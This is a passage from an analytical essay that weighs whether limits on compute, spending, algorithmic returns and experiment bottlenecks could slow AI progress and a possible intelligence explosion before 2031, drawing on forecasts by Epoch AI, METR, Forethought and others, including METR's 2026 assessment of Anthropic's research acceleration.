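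Slower growth in spending would not end progress, though. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, with about 2.5-fold of that coming from spending. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year. After five years it would be about 1,800 times today's level instead of 100,000 times. Measured in doublings per year, progress would continue at a little over 60% of its old speed.

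That calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving just as fast, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Some improvements also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, developers would stop gaining from such designs. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that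 time.

Investors could also withdraw before the economy's size becomes a limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that investment, compute and energy use could feasibly keep growing until 2030, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, which makes it more expensive for AI companies to raise money by issuing stock. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times the compute of those deployed when it was written, and that a burst bubble might reduce this by up to a factor of three. At the growth rate this implies, a threefold reduction amounts to a delay of about a year.

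A cancelled data centre reduces the world's AI compute only if the chips meant for it go unsold or sit idle. As long as packaging and memory are scarce, another buyer will probably take them. Chip sales are therefore a better indicator than the cancellations sceptics cite as a sign that the withdrawal has begun. In late October 2026, Epoch AI still found that the computing power sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. A long fall in AI shares would affect those figures only later, since companies order chips well in advance.

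*Slowdown After 2028*, a more pessimistic forecast, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If that means three to four times fewer doublings a year, annual growth would fall from today's fivefold to between 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold, about what better chips would provide if spending were flat. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

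### How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how many years of delay a slowdown of this kind would cause. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months.

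Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments. If *g* stands for a growth rate, the model implies

*g*(horizon) = *e* × [*g*(training compute) + *r* × *g*(experimental compute)].

Here *e* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. *r* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when experimental compute rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

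Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms. They estimated *e* at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by about 37%. A straight line relating the logarithms of compute and horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. But the horizon leveled off slightly for the largest models.

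They then combined the model with OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to take place after the slowdown begins. If progress halves in speed at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later arrives one year late, and one due three years later arrives three years late. In general,

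delay = (*T* − *S*) × (*v*/*w* − 1),

where *T* is the date when the old trend would have reached the milestone, *S* is the date of the slowdown, and *v* and *w* are the speeds before and after it. A slowdown gives no protection at all against a system that developers would build before it starts.

A shift from 2029 to 2033 would put the milestone outside the five-year window. If takeover required agents that could do month-long tasks, and the model were right, the limit on compute would be nearly enough to make a takeover within that window implausible. The delay could also be longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the benefit of extra compute to shrink at larger scales, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

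The assumption most favourable to sceptics is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute. This rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding large numbers of AI researchers might make a much bigger difference.

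The forecast also starts from an outdated trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used. When they wrote in November 2025, agents were about six doublings short of month-long tasks, which they would have reached in 2029 on the old trend. At the new rate, six doublings take less than two years, so agents would reach month-long tasks in 2027, before the expected slowdown. If the faster trend continues, limits on compute would mainly delay milestones beyond month-long tasks.

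The faster trend may depend on compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the company's recent acceleration once the growth of its research compute is included. If so, a chip shortage would slow the faster trend as well.

### The claimed pretraining plateau

Some sceptics have argued that scaling was already failing. In 2024 and 2025 people often said that pretraining had "hit a wall", meaning that larger training runs no longer produced much better models. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) made a related argument against an intelligence explosion. One of its charts shows loss declining steadily from 2012 to 2025 with no acceleration.

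El Louadi calculated the losses on that chart, rather than measuring them, by applying a scaling law published in 2020 to the growth of training compute in Epoch AI's data. Because both the compute growth and the formula are smooth, the curve had to be smooth too, so the chart could not have shown an acceleration even if one had occurred. A second chart compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any exam must shrink as scores approach 100%, whether or not research is becoming less productive.

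The measured losses that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 were flatter than El Louadi's calculated line suggested. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Those who said that pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI up to the end of 2025.

The loss then began to fall quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain place the break in February 2026 and found a sevenfold acceleration, which raised the yearly improvement in perplexity from about 2% to about 14%. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens.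 If one company's model splits a passage into twice as many tokens as the other's, its average loss per token is half as large even when both models predict the passage equally well.

There are several explanations for the break in OpenAI's curve. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) attributes it to delayed research arriving all at once. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Around March 2026 it finished a base model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. gw considers this account the default explanation but does not claim to have proved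 it.

If gw is right, the rate since February is a poor guide to the future, and the average fall in loss since 2022 is a better one. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

Part of the flat stretch may reflect how OpenAI names its products. According to the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, most of OpenAI's releases are modifications of a few base models. Several releases in a row could have almost the same loss because OpenAI had not trained a new base model between them.

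The measurements could also be misleading. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made in 2024. That would help explain the flat stretch but not the fall in 2026. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's whole shape might be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape.

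AI may also have helped with the research. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. The published curve does not show how much of the fall in loss came from AI's help rather than from larger training runs or delayed human research. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If the recent models lay on the old scaling curve, more compute would explain the whole fall. Better methods or data would have to explain any drop below that curve.

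A plateau of almost three years in pretraining, which had been the main method of improving AI, did not slow AI progress overall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning made up for the missing gains. Sceptics can reply that reinforcement learning was a new method with easy gains available, and that developers may not find another such method when the next plateau comes.

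### Physical ceilings

Physics also limits computation, since Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use this minimum in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, to estimate that conventional chips could become about three million times more energy-efficient than today's. They also estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and that better software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10¹³. The software figure is especially uncertain because it rests on a comparison with human learning and a guess at how far learning could improve on the brain.

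People also dispute how close the brain is to these limits. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it is around five times as efficient as a current AI chip and still several hundred thousand times below the limit Davidson and colleagues calculate. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is far from optimal. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell replies that most of the brain's energy goes into carrying signals reliably over distances, and that the brain is close to the practical limit once that energy is counted.

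Even if Cannell is right, this would limit how much thinking a machine can do per unit of energy, and a machine can use far more energy than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. The ceilings in Forethought's note would not be reached by 2031 either. Five years of threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would improve software about 240-fold, so the estimate of 10¹³ could be ten billion times too high and still leave room for that improvement.

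## Whether AI research that speeds itself up would fizzle out

Shortages of chips and money would matter less if AI systems kept finding ways to get more out of existing hardware. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

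The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress in industries from farming to computer chips has taken more and more researchers. In the United States as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. David Thorstad relies on this pattern in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad argues that an explosion requires fast growth over many rounds of improvement, and that each round uses up more of the easy ideas.

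People who expect an explosion generally accept that research gets harder, but they think automated researchers will multiply and improve quickly enough to make up for it.

### The Jones model of research

A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes the disagreement precise. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for the number of researchers. Then

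growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*ᵐ / *A*ⁿ,

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *m* describes how much extra researchers help. If *m* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is smaller, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *n* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *n* is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once efficiency has doubled.

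If *n* is above zero, a fixed number of researchers will progress more and more slowly. To keep the growth rate constant, *L*ᵐ has to grow as fast as *A*ⁿ, so efficiency doubles *m*/*n* times for each doubling of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call *m*/*n* the return to research.

The return varies widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers needed for chip progress has increased 18-fold since the early 1970s, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so the return was around 5. Output per person in the United States grows by about 2% a year, or a little under 30% in the 13 years that research effort takes to double, so the return there is only about 0.4. Research got harder in both cases, but each doubling of effort produced more than ten times as many doublings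 for chips.

### When AI does the research

In Jones's model, people do the research, and their number does not depend on how good the technology is. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The equation then becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*ᵐ⁻ⁿ, with *k* now a different constant.

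If *m* is smaller than *n*, the return to research is below 1 and progress slows as efficiency rises. If they are equal, progress is steady. If *m* is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and *m* is 1.

| Return to research | Time for the second doubling | Growth in efficiency over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | About 70-fold |
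| 1 | 6 months | About 1,000-fold |
| 1.33 | 5 months | Infinite after a little over three years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. To show that AI progress would fizzle out, a sceptic therefore has to show that the return is below 1, not only that research has diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case of infinite growth, which is impossible in practice because some limit would stop it first. They are more interested in self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even though human labour and compute stay fixed.

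AI does not yet do all the research, so they also need a condition for the mixture of people and machines that exists now. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity. If any of them is close to zero, the loop is weak, however large the others are. AI could automate every research task and still not meet the condition, or meet it before automating everything.

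### Estimates of the return to software research

The case for a return above 1 comes mainly from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no new chips. To measure past progress, they collected estimates of how long efficiency took to double:

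| Type of AI | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems | 16 months |
| Running image recognition systems | 15 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training language models | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, measured by cost | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for language models. The eight-month figure is probably too slow because it omits improvements made after pretraining, and the 3.6-month figure is probably too fast because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for part of the fall in cost. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of human researchers. That implies a return above 1, so fully automated research would accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

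In this comparison, human researchers get credit for progress that also depended on a rapidly growing supply of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and compute. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort tripled each year. By one widely used estimate, algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year. That makes the return to research effort exactly 1, on the border between slowing down and speeding up.

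Other estimates of efficiency growth put the return on either side of the threshold. One study estimates 2.5-fold growth a year for pretraining at the largest scales, which implies a return of about 0.8. Another estimates tenfold growth a year for all stages of training, which implies about 2.1. The data are too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Software also doesn't always improve quickly. In a study of algorithms of all kinds that Eth and Davidson cite, nearly half of the families hardly improved over several decades.

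### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

For the rest of the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They compare models trained with different amounts of compute and estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). At a threefold gain per year, algorithmic progress therefore adds about 7 points a year.

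With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At 15% per point, the 7 points gained by tripling efficiency would roughly triple research effort, just enough to maintain the pace of progress after the easier ideas are used up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

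Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

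At 9% a point, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. Tripling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold, and progress would slow unless more people and chips made up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration but could enter one soon.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the return to research. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported gain of 9% would already exceed it. If efficiency has been growing only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Recent research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than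 threefold a year. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, although some algorithms bring large benefits only in large training runs.

The 9% figure has different problems. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate. That gain comes from a survey in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between two other models. The gain also applies only to people's own work, which is one part of research. If labour and experiments matter equally, making people four times as productive only doubles research effort, which lowers the figure to about 4% a point.

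On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtful help to doing much of the coding. If productivity had stayed flat for the first 8 points and then quadrupled over the last 8, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to keep rising, as it has before. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which produced little of practical use. They also cite a test in which Claude and human researchers chose the next step in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

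### How much more productive AI researchers have become

Most of the figures for researcher productivity are self-reported. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Anthropic staff reported fourfold gains with Mythos Preview, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports of about twelvefold gains from Anthropic's latest internal models. Self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, although they believed it had sped them up.

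An earlier survey at Anthropic asked staff about using Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in May and thought it gave little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Records of work avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they can overstate productivity gains. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analyzes the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and the amount of useful code with it. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers can replace some of their other work with code or that much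 of the extra code is not very useful. A July note from METR (2026) lists several reasons the extra code might be less useful. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, and it may produce huge amounts of minor code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

Even a reliable figure for how much more productive researchers have become would not directly show how much faster AI is improving, and estimates of the relationship vary. The July note's guess is that Anthropic's overall research and development would double in speed once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. It treats a fourfold speed-up from Mythos as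 unlikely, and its best guess is about 1.55-fold. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of progress might require a labour speed-up of about tenfold. Observed changes in the pace of progress are therefore valuable evidence, because using them does not require a conversion from staff reports about their own work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published an estimate of that change in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds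 that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

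Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. These figures come largely from tasks with clear answers, so they are weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade.

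METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. That fits Epoch AI's finding that an earlier industry-wide acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which human researchers had developed.

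The 80% figure is one of the weakest in the assessment, at least for outsiders. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But in Tadepalli's analysis, which counts all the compute Anthropic uses for research, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate, so readers cannot tell which analysis handles research compute better. Anthropic said it made redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

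METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence about technical hurdles because METR had seen internal data that sceptics and optimists usually have to guess at. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. The finding also covers only the first of the five years up to the end of 2031.

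METR did not conclude from a faster pace of research alone that a catastrophe was imminent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but it still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

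### Why a doubled pace does not show that acceleration sustains itself

Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate, for example after a single jump in productivity. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, with a return of 1, and a new AI tool suddenly doubles the amount of research that everyone gets done. Progress doubles in speed at first, but researchers now use up the easy ideas sooner, so the pace falls to 1.2 times the old one after a year and 1.06 times after two. Algorithms remain almost twice as efficient as they would have been without the tool.

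However, a single jump does not describe Anthropic's past year well. Mowshowitz thinks its public models' scores could fit one large step at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that its unreleased models' scores rule this out. If he is right, AI's contribution has probably kept growing.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how large that contribution would have to be. Training compute also drives progress, but it has not sped up enough to explain the change, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. If algorithms and training compute had each supplied half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and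 if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because the remaining ideas are harder to find after several months of faster progress. That is close to the twelvefold gain staff report, though both numbers are rough.

But a growing contribution from AI does not show that the loop is self-sustaining. Suppose the loop is half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. Each 1% of growth in efficiency that comes from people and chips then lets AI add another 0.5%, which lets it add another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The loop therefore doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and the pace stays doubled for as long as human labour and compute keep growing. If they stopped growing, progress would slow. The 9% calibration implies a loop slightly stronger than this, so it is compatible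 with a doubling of the kind METR observed.

Researchers can't tell a loop of this strength from a self-sustaining one without knowing what happens when staff and compute stay fixed, and Anthropic's grew throughout the period. The value of each additional ECI point is a less direct test. If staff really went from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain, and labour makes up half of research effort, the recent gain meets the 15% threshold only if that increase took fewer than about four ECI points. The two figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is not conclusive, but a company could ask the same questions after each new model.

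In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than before, because AI is already better at it than expected and is improving faster. But Davidson is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. METR's findings suggest that a rise in ECI adds more research labour than Davidson had thought, and that limited compute had not prevented a roughly twofold speed-up. Compute could still become a constraint later, though, and Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

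Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, moved further. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its AI. Before METR's assessment, the team member with the shortest timeline had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. Their forecast is mainly about when AI can take over the research, so a sceptic could accept it and still think that progress would slow afterwards.

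### Gains that run out

AI research that speeds itself up could fizzle out if AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process becomes just under twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much compute as before. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the feedback loop sustains itself for a time and then weakens until AI learns to improve the parts that are holding it back.

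They also cite METR's tests on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. According to interviews with the contributors, each 1% increase in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found the first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, as one would expect if agents quickly find the easy improvements and then have trouble with the rest. The test covers one task, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and the results date from July 2026. A better agent might also find improvements that the tested agents missed.

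Progress might also stay concentrated in tasks whose results a computer can check, including many that make algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Narrow acceleration could still spread to other tasks if, for instance, a narrow system discovered a method that let models learn from far fewer examples.

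A process that fizzles out could still produce dangerous AI if it starts fast enough and slows gradually enough. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose this cuts the time it takes algorithmic efficiency to double from six months to one month, while the number of chips stays fixed. With a return to research of 0.8, progress slows from the start, but efficiency still grows more than 100-fold in the first year and about 23,000-fold in five years. With a return of 0.4, like that for the US economy, efficiency grows about 8-fold in the first year and 23-fold in five years, compared with about 240-fold in five years at the present rate.

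A return of 0.8 would therefore disprove Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it would offer little protection before 2031; a return of 0.4 would support the sceptics' case much more strongly. Both calculations assume that the AI researchers have enough compute for their experiments and get results quickly.

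## Whether scarce compute and slow training runs cap the speed

An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for the trial training runs that test its ideas. Sceptics conclude that once a company has enough AI researchers to keep its chips busy with well-chosen experiments, adding more would achieve very little. People who expect an intelligence explosion may answer that progress would still continue at a very high speed. Sceptics reply that this speed would not last, because ideas get harder to find and the company has a limited number of chips.

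### A formula for labour and compute

Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. To make it precise, researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed a formula that economists use for factories, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Applied to AI research, it is

speed = [*a* × *K*ˢ + (1 − *a*) × *L*ˢ]¹ᐟˢ.

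Here *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. *K*, *L* and the speed of software progress all equal 1 today. The weight *a* reflects how much compute matters compared with labour, and Davidson sets it to one half. The exponent *s*, which economists usually write as ρ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *s* is above zero, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If *s* is below zero, they are complements, and the amount of compute caps the speed.

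If *s* = −0.2, *L*ˢ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, and only the compute term remains. The speed then approaches ½ raised to the power of −5, which is 32. Even an infinite number of perfect researchers could not make software improve more than 32 times as fast as it does today. The table shows how the speed rises towards that limit.

| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | Speed if *s* = −0.4 | Speed if *s* = −0.2 | Speed if *s* = 0 |
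|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million-fold | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The Epoch researchers used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those values would cap the speed of AI research somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's.

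### How fast progress would be under a cap

A cap on speed can still allow a lot of progress. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrived overnight, the return to research was 1 (the borderline between slowing down and speeding up), and compute for experiments kept tripling every year. With a cap of 32, algorithms would end up about 32 times as efficient as they would have been otherwise. That is a lead of a little over three years at the usual threefold improvement a year, and two-thirds of the 32-fold gain would arrive within the first year. With a cap of 5.7, the lead would be about a year and seven months.

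The cap matters much more if the supply of compute stops growing. In the same example with a cap of 32, efficiency would rise about 36-fold in the first year but only about 180-fold in five years, compared with about 240-fold in five years at the present rate. By then, scarce compute and hard-to-find ideas would have cancelled out the whole benefit of unlimited researchers. The sceptics' argument therefore also depends on the total supply of chips, which will probably keep growing before 2031, though perhaps more slowly.

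### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks the true value of *s* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and distrusts the economic estimates for several reasons. The estimates come from workplaces where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, possibly because firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Factories take years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

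The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more factory workers rather than better ones. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a laboratory plainly gains more from brilliant staff than a factory does.

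Better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The supply of experiments would then grow during the explosion, but it is fixed in the sceptics' formula.

Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. More efficient training doesn't let a company run more of these experiments if it also makes its largest models bigger. Davidson replies that past progress counts against this argument. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving. But the number of researchers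 was also rising, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

A commenter on the note criticized the formula with a thought experiment about a world that has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. Someone in Bob's world could apply the formula with *s* = −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. That is absurd, since real companies already progress much faster than Bob could.

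Davidson answered that the formula assumes neither input is a bottleneck at the start. In Bob's world labour would be the bottleneck, so nobody would pay for more chips. Real companies pay enormous sums for both researchers and chips, which suggests both are still useful. Davidson was more impressed by the commenter's historical argument. Compute for experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour has grown far less. If the two were strong complements, extra compute should have become nearly worthless by now.

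The commenter then imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If that company would progress about ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of speed and skill to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the version of the objection based on near-frontier experiments. A sceptic can still accept the coincidence, and has some reason to, because OpenAI's researchers do complain that they lack compute.

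### Evidence from four laboratories

The exponent would ideally come from data on AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations gives one company's staff numbers, wages, compute price and compute use for one year.

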